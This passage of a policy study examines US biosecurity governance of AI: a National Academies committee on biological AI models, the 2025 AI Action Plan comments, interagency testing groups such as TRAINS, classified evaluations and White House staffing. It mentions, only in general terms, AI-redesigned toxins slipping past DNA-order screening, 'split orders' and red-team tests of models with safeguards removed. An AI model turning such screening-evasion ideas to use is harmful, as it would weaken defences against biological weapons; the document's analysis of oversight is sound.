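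The committee had 12 members. Its co-chairs were the virologist Michael Imperiale, who had led an Academies study of synthetic biology and biodefence in 2018, and Lynda Stuart, who ran the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The other members included computer scientists, a virologist from the high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick and the chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers cells for other firms.

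Several members disclosed ties to AI companies in their biographies in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. Ethan Jackson ran Microsoft's biosecurity platform and had been lead author of the company's response to Biden's order on AI and biological threats. Bradley Malin was a Microsoft consultant. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins had taken part in research for OpenAI as an expert in spring 2024. Heidi Howard led Google DeepMind evaluations of whether language models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though the list of members at the front of the report gives only Howard's university post.

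AI companies employ many of the people who understand these models, so a committee without any ties to them would have known less. The study also left out chatbots, so members did not have to judge some of the companies' most important products. But AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind makes, was well within the study's scope.

On 21 June 2024, officials from the National Security Council (NSC) and the Defense Department briefed the committee. The agenda, the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024), allowed 25 minutes for their presentation and 30 for discussion. The committee then closed the meeting to discuss an outline of the report. It heard evidence on four days between August and October. The National Academies list John Jumper of Google DeepMind and David Baker of Stuart's institute among the speakers. Jumper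 and Baker shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper's colleague Demis Hassabis. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several virologists also spoke.

At least one speaker clearly influenced the text. Jason McLellan, a vaccine researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, described scientists' attempt to use AlphaFold 3 to design an mpox vaccine. The developers initially refused access because they had planned to block work on certain viral sequences, and they took several weeks to grant it. The National Academies used the episode as their main example of how safety controls can obstruct legitimate research. People the committee did not invite could send written evidence, but they could not answer members' questions in person.

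### What biological AI models could do in 2025

The National Academies committee asked how much AI helps at each stage of engineering biology: designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the results. It found that AI helps most with design, and that the tools did not necessarily make the laboratory work easier.

Toxins were the most immediate concern. Existing tools could redesign a toxin using different amino acids, and the new version might get past the screening of DNA orders. The committee expected any harm to be local, since a toxin cannot spread from person to person as a virus can.

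Making an existing pathogen more dangerous was harder. The tools might predict particular features related to virulence, but virulence depends on many interacting genes and on evolutionary pressures. Researchers had too little data on these to train models. The committee concluded that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

### The recommendations on data and monitoring

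Because a shortage of data was limiting the models, the committee wanted the government to watch for new datasets as an early warning. In Recommendation 2, it asked the Defense Department and AISI to write an "if-then" strategy. If researchers found clear links between viral sequences and virulence, for example, officials would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of weapons development. The committee said the strategy needed thresholds for action but left the agencies to choose them.

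Most of the other recommendations aimed to increase the benefits of AI. The committee wanted agencies to fund AI-designed vaccines and treatments, build public datasets for training biological models, and treat federal biological databases as strategic assets. It also proposed a partnership with industry that could provide computing power and AI tools quickly in an emergency.

The committee did not fully reconcile these two aims. A public dataset linking viral sequences to virulence would help vaccine designers, but under Recommendation 2 such a dataset would be a warning sign. Three months earlier, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had proposed keeping a small category of such data off the open internet. Biden had asked for ways to reduce the risks of training AI on government data, but none of the committee's recommendations would restrict access to that data.

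### The findings that later work has overtaken

The finding that no AI tool could design a new virus went out of date within six months, when the Stanford and Arc Institute team posted a preprint in September 2025 about its AI-designed bacteriophages. Brian Hie, whose laboratory led that work, had written the committee's background paper on AI models. The experiment also showed that suitable training data existed for at least some viruses, because the team had refined its model on genomes of related bacteriophages.

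The experiment is weaker evidence about pandemics, because bacteriophages do not infect people and the team used a well-studied one as a template. But it came close to meeting one of the committee's triggers, a model that could "predictably generate" a new replicating virus. Most of the designs failed, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the successes were predictable. A numerical threshold set in advance would have settled that question.

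The decision to leave out chatbots has also become a bigger problem. In July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* concluded that large language models could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. An official who relied only on the Academies' report would know little about this.

### Use of the report in federal policy

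The government made policy on the same subject before the study came out. On 24 October 2024, three weeks after the committee's last public meeting, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. He told AISI to write guidance on measuring whether AI models could help someone develop biological weapons, and told OSTP, the NSC and the White House pandemic office to write guidance on in silico research. The committee's report came out almost five months later, when Trump was in office.

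The closest federal match to Recommendation 2 is the interagency monitoring group in the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research. The Academies may have influenced this provision, but officials could easily have had the idea themselves. The provision, which Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes, does not include the committee's system of datasets and triggers.

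The recommendations on data also resemble part of a Senate bill, S. 4069, which would have NIST set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI. One committee member, Alexander Titus, also sat on Congress's biotechnology commission, which may have given the committee's ideas another way to reach legislators. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill in its November 2026 briefing on AI and biosecurity but does not mention the Academies' report.

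It may be too early to judge the 2025 report's influence, since the list from Gerald Fink's Academies committee still shapes federal policy two decades later. But that list describes kinds of experiment, which change slowly. Much of the 2025 report describes what software could do at the time, so officials needed to use it quickly.

### When a study is worth the wait

Unlike people answering an RFI, the committee had a year to work, could question a Nobel-winning protein designer and the officials who wanted the advice, and had nine outside reviewers check its draft. But officials waited more than sixteen months between ordering the study and receiving the report, while AISI took 60 days to collect answers to its RFI on the same models. The report does not include the price of the contract, but it lists ten staff members who supported the committee, so the study must have cost far more than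 an RFI, even though Academies members volunteer their time.

The Academies also will not revise a published report when the science changes, although they may begin a new study. The 2025 report still states that no AI tool can design a new virus. The Academies offer "rapid expert consultations" on narrow questions, but these contain no policy recommendations.

After a change of administration, there may be no officials interested in a finished study, and FACA does not require an agency to respond to the Academies' advice. The officials who briefed the committee in June 2024 worked for an administration that had seven months left. A full study is therefore better suited to questions whose answers will last, such as which kinds of data should be monitored, than to a survey of current AI abilities.

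### The current study

The Academies are now studying how to prepare for biological threats designed with AI, with a focus on vaccines and other medical countermeasures (*Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, project CHPP-LSB-25-04). This time the statement of task includes large language models, and the committee is to advise developers on preventing misuse.

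The study's sponsor is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development. CEPI is less likely than a federal agency to lose interest in the results after a change of administration in Washington, but no federal agency has commissioned the advice. The special FACA section applies only to studies under an agreement with an agency, so it does not appear to cover this one, though the Academies have published the members' biographies anyway.

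Three of the committee's 15 members are former White House staff, according to the National Academies. Elizabeth Cameron twice helped establish and lead the NSC's biodefence directorate. Samantha Arnett also served on the NSC staff and now investigates possible weapons-related misuse of OpenAI's systems. Stephanie Guerra worked on biodefence at OSTP, then moved to AISI and was the contact there for the 2024 RFI on chemical and biological models. Guerra now leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND. Guerra may bring the committee some knowledge of the responses to the RFI, which NIST never summarised.

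Cameron also has a leading role in a contract with CEPI, the study's sponsor. Another member, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, has led research on how protein-design tools can defeat DNA screening, which the 2025 committee considered the most immediate danger. He has also helped develop better screening methods. The National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* announces a workshop to inform the study. Outside experts can contribute there or send written evidence while the committee is still at work.

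## The 2025 request for information on the AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, seventeen days after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the White House asked the public what its own AI policy should include. It received more than 10,000 responses. The AI Action Plan, published in July, contained several biosecurity measures that outside experts had requested. Officials might well have included these measures even if they had read none of the comments, because most were already federal policy or close to it.

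### The notice

Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January and given officials 180 days to write it. The President's science adviser, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the National Security Advisor led the work. OSTP collected the comments through NITRD, a programme that coordinates federal computing research.

In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), OSTP asked only one question, about what the "highest priority policy actions" should be. Four months earlier, AISI had asked 23 detailed questions about chemical and biological models. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including data centres, export controls, "national security and defense" and "risks, regulation and governance", but not biology. Biosecurity experts could therefore write about whatever they thought most important,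 but they were competing for officials' attention with people writing about many other AI issues.

OSTP said it wanted actions that would sustain American "AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Respondents had 37 days, until 15 March, and could send up to 15 pages by email or post. They had to state that the government could reuse their text "without attribution". An official could therefore easily copy a good paragraph into the plan, and others would struggle to trace its source. OSTP promised to consider the comments but did not promise a summary or a reply.

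### Who answered

NITRD posted 10,068 responses on 24 April, after removing duplicate and off-topic submissions. The White House (2025) said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. Most of the comments were about whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted work.

The Institute for Progress used AI to extract recommendations from every response. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 responses, about 93 per cent, came from individuals. Around 95 per cent of these concerned AI and copyright, and over 90 per cent were very short, negative and without policy substance. The 721 responses from organisations contained 4,784 recommendations. The institute published these in a searchable database, sorted by topic and by the agency that would have to act, three months before the plan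 came out. Officials could have used it to find every proposal addressed to NIST, for example, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Two other groups analysed the same comments. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set by type of respondent and general outlook on AI. They first compared two models, which agreed on about 99 per cent of respondent types but only about 85 per cent of outlooks. They instructed the model to count all trade associations as civil society, so their results for that group include some business lobbying. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 comments from organisations with the finished plan.

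None of these analyses gives the share of comments that dealt with biological risk, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from the Institute for Progress's figures. If 5 per cent of the individual responses were about something other than copyright, there were some 470 of them. Adding the 755 responses that did not come from individuals gives about 1,200, or 12 per cent of the total. The true share must be far smaller, since those 1,200 responses covered all of AI policy. The institute's topic for evidence of AI risks had 605 recommendations, compared with 1,129 for infrastructure, and its published summary of the risk topic does not mention biology.

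### What four respondents wanted

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, sent a comment short enough to fit on about two pages. In it, Carter and Teran, in *Public Comment*, made four requests:

1. strengthen the 2024 framework for DNA screening and commit to updating it every two years;
2. give AISI a more prominent role, partly because AI companies lacked expertise in virology and molecular biology;
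3. fund research on safeguards for biological AI models and for AI agents that work in laboratories;
4. lead international efforts on AI safety and DNA screening.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent a 14-page response with 70 footnotes. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) also wanted to keep the DNA screening framework and have AISI or a successor lead the testing of models for biological risks. As in their response to AISI three months earlier, they wanted tests to focus on the most serious dangers, so that companies would not have to run dozens of costly tests for lesser ones. They wanted more data and computing power for researchers, and training for people who understand both AI and biology.

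Both organisations adapted their arguments to the new administration. Carter and Teran described safeguards as a way to keep American companies competitive. Hopkins and colleagues agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation, and argued that testing would expand the market for AI by increasing consumers' trust. They pointed out that the American DNA suppliers with the strongest screening were also market leaders. That doesn't show that screening made them successful, since large companies can more easily afford it, but the White House had indicated that it wanted to hear this kind of argument.

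The Johns Hopkins experts also had information officials may have lacked. Their centre ran a website to help laboratories and DNA suppliers follow the 2024 framework, and since Trump revoked the order behind it, people had been asking whether it still applied. The experts expected fewer suppliers were attesting to compliance as a result. They asked the administration to confirm that the framework was still in force, extend the April deadline for laboratories by a couple of months and ask users what guidance they needed. Trump instead ordered a replacement for the framework in May.

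The Institute for Progress found that developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid the subject of risk. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as an exception. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), Anthropic asked the government to preserve AISI and to test American and foreign models for national-security risks. It also reported that its newest model had become better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. Testing by AISI would have added little burden for Anthropic, which already had a voluntary agreement with AISI, and could have put pressure on competitors that tested less.

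The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen later joined the President's science advisory council, opposed new controls on the development of AI models. It wanted the government to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law, and Congress to stop states from writing their own rules for model development. Carvão and colleagues found that venture capital firms strongly favoured faster development and lighter regulation. A firm with these views could still accept DNA screening, because it regulates the sale of physical material rather than AI development.

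### Comparing the requests with the plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its "Invest in Biosecurity" section comes directly after one on testing advanced models for national-security risks. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins reviewed the relevant passages and noted which ones matched the Johns Hopkins centre's recommendations. The table compares the plan's main commitments with what the two biosecurity organisations requested in March and with earlier federal policy.

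| Commitment in the plan | NTI's comment | Johns Hopkins comment | Earlier federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with federal research funding must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | Requested | Requested | 2024 framework and May 2025 order |
| Enforce this rather than rely on voluntary attestation | Not requested | Not requested | May 2025 order |
| Develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers | Not requested | Not requested | 2024 framework did not fully address the problem |
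| Test advanced models for national-security risks, including biological ones | Requested | Requested | October 2024 memorandum and CAISI's June 2025 mission |

The White House went further on screening than either organisation had asked. Both had wanted to keep a framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance, but the plan called for enforcement. Hopkins traces the funding condition and the enforcement provision to the May order. In November 2026, the White House published its policy for carrying out the screening commitment.

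Data sharing is meant to stop "split orders", in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous sequence from different companies so that no single supplier can see what they would make together. According to Hopkins, data sharing was one of the centre's main recommendations for the replacement of the 2024 framework, which the administration was drafting at the same time. The idea is missing from the centre's March comment, so any influence the centre had on this passage probably came through that separate process. The White House also told OSTP to work out the design with government and industry. Hopkins proposed that NIST choose an outside body to run a database of suspicious orders, so that competing suppliers could not see each other's customers.

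The commitment on testing matched what NTI, Johns Hopkins and Anthropic had requested. The White House wanted CAISI to assess foreign as well as American systems, as Anthropic had suggested. Many other respondents had asked for something similar. Of the recommendations that named an office to carry them out, about 8 per cent named NIST or AISI, according to the Institute for Progress. CAISI had already announced much of this work in June, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it.

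The provisions listed in Hopkins's guide omit several requests, including a commitment to update the screening rules every two years and a research programme on safeguards for biological models. The White House wanted agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but did not require any of them to know biology, and its workforce training plans were aimed at tradespeople such as electricians. Hopkins argued that CAISI should also test a very small number of biological models, such as Evo 2, because their training data may give them more dangerous biological abilities than much larger chatbots have.

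Some of the plan's other proposals could increase the risks that the Johns Hopkins experts worried about. The White House wanted to explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train biological models, and to invest in automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. The experts welcomed the potential benefits but recommended keeping data on possible pandemic pathogens out of the sequencing programme, or at least securing it. They also wanted remote laboratories to check who their users were and what was in the samples those users sent.

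None of the four commitments in the table imposed a new duty on AI companies. The screening rules applied to federally funded institutions and their DNA suppliers, and CAISI would test models in partnership with developers. This probably made the commitments easier to accept for an administration that had promised to remove burdens from the AI industry. The plan had no legal force, as the IAPP noted, so each commitment depended on an agency acting on it later.

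### Why overlap is weak evidence of influence

Organisations submitted 4,784 recommendations, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. A match between an expert's request and the plan is therefore evidence of influence only if officials were unlikely to include the measure anyway.

A respondent who wants to know whether a comment influenced the plan should check whether the plan includes the comment's most unusual proposal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose officials had a 90 per cent chance of including DNA screening if they ignored the comments and a 95 per cent chance if they took them seriously. Screening would be only about 1.06 times as likely to appear in the plan if the comments mattered, so finding it there is almost no evidence that they did. Now suppose a single respondent had proposed an unusual design for a supplier database, and officials had a 2 per cent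 chance of arriving at it alone and a 20 per cent chance after reading the comment. That design would be ten times as likely to appear if the comment mattered, so finding it would be much stronger evidence of influence.

The screening requirement resembles the first case. It was in the 2024 framework, and Trump's May order renewed it. Respondents could still have influenced the order, because Trump signed it seven weeks after comments closed, and staff may have read the comments while drafting it. But neither NTI nor Johns Hopkins had requested the main new element, the enforcement provision. Another of the 721 organisations may have proposed it.

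The plan's treatment of the most popular requests also suggests that the administration's priorities mattered more than the comments. The IAPP found nothing in the plan on copyright, although nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters had raised it. It also found no proposal for the federal privacy law that many organisations wanted. Yet the White House gave great prominence to preventing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had mentioned. The administration already favoured most of the requests that succeeded, such as investment in energy and data centres. Comments may have affected the details, but the IAPP could not have detected this because it compared broad themes.

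Internal records would be the best evidence of a comment's influence. If a draft from early March lacked the passage on data sharing and one from May had it, officials must have added it between those dates. An email in which a staff member forwarded a comment and suggested using it would be stronger evidence. Researchers could request such records from OSTP, though it may withhold internal deliberations. Distinctive wording can also help trace influence, as it did when HHS copied a company's sentence into its 2023 DNA screening guidance.

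Interviews with the drafters would help test other explanations. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff author, was an AI policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center until he joined OSTP in April 2025, after the comment period had closed. Officials like Ball arrive with their own opinions and contacts. A comment may still have some influence if an official who already holds the same view uses it to persuade a colleague.

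### Research on whether comments change policy

Political scientists have studied this question mainly in rulemaking, where they can check whether the changes between the proposed and final rules match what commenters wanted.

Marissa Golden did this by hand in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) for about ten rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the highway safety agency and the housing department. Businesses sent most of the comments at the first two agencies, but Golden found little sign that they had undue influence. The sample was too small to show whether this was typical.

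Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used a larger sample in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. For each comment, they recorded whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation, and they compared this with how the final rule changed. Agencies tended to shift rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This is a correlation, so some businesses may have asked for changes that officials already intended to make. A scale from more to less regulation also misses many technical changes, such as those HHS made to its DNA screening guidance.

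Comments on the AI Action Plan resemble those that Keith Naughton and colleagues studied in *Understanding Commenter Influence During Agency Rule Development* (2009). The study examined comments submitted before an agency publishes a proposed rule, mainly at the Department of Transportation, and found that early commenters can help decide what the agency proposes, and even whether it proposes anything. This supports the common advice to get involved early. But the study mainly covers one department that routinely writes regulations, and it does not show how a White House office drafts a political plan.

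*Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 campaigns in which organisations had supporters send the EPA identical or nearly identical comments, and found that the campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules. This may be partly because campaigns often demand that an agency adopt or abandon a whole rule, which it is unlikely to do at the comment stage. The study covers only the EPA. The outcome of the copyright comments on the AI Action Plan fits this finding, but Trump's view that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation may be enough to explain that outcome.

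*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two more recent findings. A survey of 115 former EPA regulators found that they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

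Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI. The comments came from 40 federal dockets, most of which did not propose a rule. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This should partly reassure academics who worry that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence. But Tran and colleagues could not test whether better-documented comments had more influence on officials, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation.

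### Why requests for information may be different

These findings may not apply to RFIs, partly because an RFI usually comes without a draft. OSTP published only a question and then a finished plan, so researchers have no draft to compare with the plan. They can compare the plan with earlier policy, but an administration may change its mind for many reasons unrelated to comments.

Unlike an agency proposing a rule, OSTP also had no legal duty to answer comments on the Action Plan. This may have made officials less attentive to comments, and it gave them less reason to report which ones they had used. Love's result cannot apply directly to the plan, because OSTP did not publish a list of comments with its responses.

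On the other hand, respondents to an RFI may have more influence over the agenda than people who comment on a proposed rule. By the time an agency proposes a rule, its staff have usually spent months or years on it and have reasons to defend it. Officials who publish an RFI may not yet have decided what to do. The advantage is greatest when officials are looking for ideas on a subject they know little about. It was probably small for DNA screening in 2025, which already had a detailed framework and supporters in the government.

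Officials can also publish an RFI without seeking out the people whose answers they most need. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI in three countries, including a 2024 request by the Commerce Department's telecommunications office about openly released AI models. The office accepted answers online, by post and by telephone, but the study found little evidence of targeted outreach beyond speeches and formal channels. An open notice favours organisations like NTI and Johns Hopkins, which already follow the Federal Register, over the small laboratories that build many biological models.

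Future studies of influence through RFIs will need to include requests that led to no government document. Tran and colleagues included only dockets to which the government had responded with a document such as a report or guidance. That rule suited their question about evidence, but in a study of influence it would exclude many failures, probably including AISI's 2024 request on chemical and biological models.

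## Interagency groups on AI and biology since 2024

Anyone could answer AISI's 2024 questions about biological AI models or the White House's 2025 question about its AI Action Plan. But the officials who test AI models for biological dangers or track what the models can do mostly work in interagency groups that outsiders cannot join. These groups publish very little, so most public information about them comes from short official announcements and newspaper articles with anonymous sources.

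### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, while its request for information on chemical and biological models was still open, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and NIH. They planned to develop new tests, assess national-security risks together and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. AISI listed chemical and biological security among the taskforce's main subjects, along with nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

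NIH was the only health agency on the taskforce's list of members. The list did not include OSTP or HHS's preparedness office, which had written most federal policy on DNA screening. Much of the taskforce's biological expertise therefore probably came from NIH and the national laboratories. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State announced in December 2024 that it was one of the ten laboratories taking part (PNNL 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the new ones.

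TRAINS does not appear to have published its own report. Its clearest known activity is helping with CAISI's tests of commercial models. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations dealt with biology or how many involved the taskforce.

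A month later CAISI lost most of its public role. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while officials carried out the executive order on AI security that Trump had signed the week before. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement. The account rests on unnamed sources, but the White House did not deny it. A spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and working closely together.

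CAISI continued to test models internally. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and a company had published a chemistry test developed with the center. There appears to be no public information since May on whether TRAINS still meets, or whether the security agencies now in charge of classified testing use its work on biology.

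### Classified tests and who can see them

In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Biden had told the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI to plan classified tests of whether advanced models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department was also to start a pilot project to provide facilities for these tests. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Developers therefore had no duty to submit their models.

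The government has good reasons to classify such tests. A realistic set of questions about making a biological weapon would show which steps the government considers hardest, and an attacker would learn from the results which model to use. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good.

The agencies had about seven months to write their plan, so it was due four months into Trump's term. Neither the plan nor any results from the pilot project appear to be public. Trump left the memorandum in force until 5 June 2026, when he replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI, at suitable levels of classification, and ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The public text does not mention biology, and its 15 addressees do not include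 the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI, or the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The annex may deal with biological weapons, or officials may have continued Biden's biological tests by other means.

Three days earlier, Trump's executive order on AI security had given the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking advanced models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the framework by early August but had still not released it in September. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say whether a company took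 part. A biologist outside government therefore cannot tell whether the framework includes biological tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy organisation, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

An expert needs a security clearance to see classified tests. Experts can't apply on their own; a federal agency or a company with classified contracts must sponsor them. Investigators then check matters such as finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Only US citizens normally qualify, which excludes many of the people who build biological AI models. Even someone with a clearance can see only the material needed for a particular task. People with clearances may also have to submit their writing for government review before they publish it, which is unattractive to academics whose careers depend on publishing.

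A virologist may suspect that a classified government test of AI models measures textbook knowledge and misses the practical skills that novices lack, but can't check the questions without a clearance. The virologist can still criticise published tests that may have the same fault, or write new questions from unclassified material for officials to use. But the officials may not be able to say whether they used the questions or how the models scored, so the virologist may never learn enough to improve the next contribution.

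### The groups announced in July 2026

OSTP's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research also provides for three interagency groups, though it exempts most purely computational work. The table shows what is public about these groups and about TRAINS.

| Group | Who convenes it | Task | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS | CAISI, now CAISSI | Test AI models for national-security risks, including chemical and biological ones | The founding agencies and ten national laboratories, with more than 10 agencies by May 2026 |
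| AI and biology monitoring group | OSTP | Monitor advances where AI and biology meet, including in silico research | None |
| Working group on privately funded research | Not stated | Explore regulations, laws or other action on risky research, including research without federal money | None |
| Implementation coordination group | Executive Office of the President | Align funding agencies' plans for carrying out the policy | Funding agencies and "relevant departments" |

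The U.S. government gives no names, meeting dates or contact points for the three new groups, and does not say whether any of them will publish its findings. It set no deadline for OSTP to convene the monitoring group, which may not have met yet, and did not say what the group should do if it found something alarming. The policy gives this group power only to monitor, although Nextgov described it as an oversight body that would review the use of AI in biology.

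The working group on privately funded research has a harder job because the government controls most laboratories through their funding. The government concedes in a footnote to the policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. Trump's May 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding within 180 days, by early November 2025. Eight months after that deadline, the footnote still described the options as something a working group "will" explore.

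Officials may at least get better information about this research. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must now report each year any privately funded work that meets either of the policy's definitions. The funding agencies pass the reports on to OSTP, the National Security Advisor and the White House budget office, and treat them as confidential business information where appropriate, so outsiders will probably see little of this information. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report anything, which leaves a large gap if a private laboratory is the first to build a dangerous AI-designed virus.

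Politico reported in August 2026 that the White House was also starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top official at HHS. A Washington Post article later that month, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, mentioned the initiative but didn't give its name, members or task. If the cybersecurity office is the one Cairncross runs, as seems likely, the officials who took charge of testing AI for hacking risks now have a role in biological risks too. An expert who knows only the health agencies and OSTP might miss them.

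### The shrinking White House biosecurity team

The Post's article focused on how few people at the White House still worked on the subject. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 staff worked on biosecurity, coordinating agencies and giving senior officials scientific advice. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned. Three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

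The administration removed all the staff of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created after COVID-19, and closed a health-security unit at the National Security Council. It also broke up the parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. In their place, the White House relied on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

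The figures come from former officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom may resent losing their jobs or seeing their work undone. But most of them had served under both presidents, and a separate source supports the general picture. In April 2026, four months before the Post's article, a biosecurity workshop report from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noted that the White House's central coordinating function had stood down (CGSR 2026). The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* takes its staffing numbers from the Post, so it is not independent evidence. It does point out, in the administration's favour, that a separate pandemic office had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence.

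A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official said the administration had been developing policy for over a year and was strengthening Biden's DNA screening rules, which the official described as inadequate and technically limited despite the number of staff who had worked on them. The official did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. The new screening policy came out that November, fifteen months after its original deadline. So a small team can produce policy, though the delay is consistent with the former officials' complaint.

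The White House had started to rebuild by then, reviving the pandemic office that spring as Ebola spread in Africa. Sara Brenner came on loan from HHS to lead the office, and Rachel Idowu returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse, according to NOTUS. A White House spokesperson said the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

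A smaller team gives outside experts fewer officials to brief, and the right one is more likely to leave before acting on the advice. It also gives more influence to the few advisers who gain access. The RAND researcher may have had more say than most people who answered a request for information, because so few others there knew the subject. But the junior fellow could not have seen the classified intelligence that discussions of biological weapons often depend on.

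### Whether companies have better access

OpenAI held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies in the summer of 2026, a person familiar with the meetings told the Post. A year earlier it had briefed the administration after its researchers concluded that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, which the company defines as one that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. It then hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters in July 2025 to discuss using AI for biological defence. It has since worked to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of GPT for biodefence. (The Post notes that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

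No university scientist is known to have had anything like this access since 2025. David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine who worked on pandemic response in Biden's White House, told the Post he was getting "very frustrated". The comparison is a little unfair, though, because reporters are much more likely to hear about a company's summit than about a professor's phone call to HHS.

Companies probably have better access to officials, who have practical reasons to give it to them. Only a developer can let the government test a model before release, with its safeguards removed. Developers also know how people use their models. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. If officials find a problem, the company can change the model within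 days, whereas an academic can only recommend a change.

But companies choose which of their findings to show and have an interest in how officials respond. A developer might play down the dangers of its own models and exaggerate the dangers of freely downloadable ones, because rules on those would hurt its competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had tested leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, and found that they lacked the same protections. That may well be true, but an official would want the tests repeated by someone who isn't selling a product.

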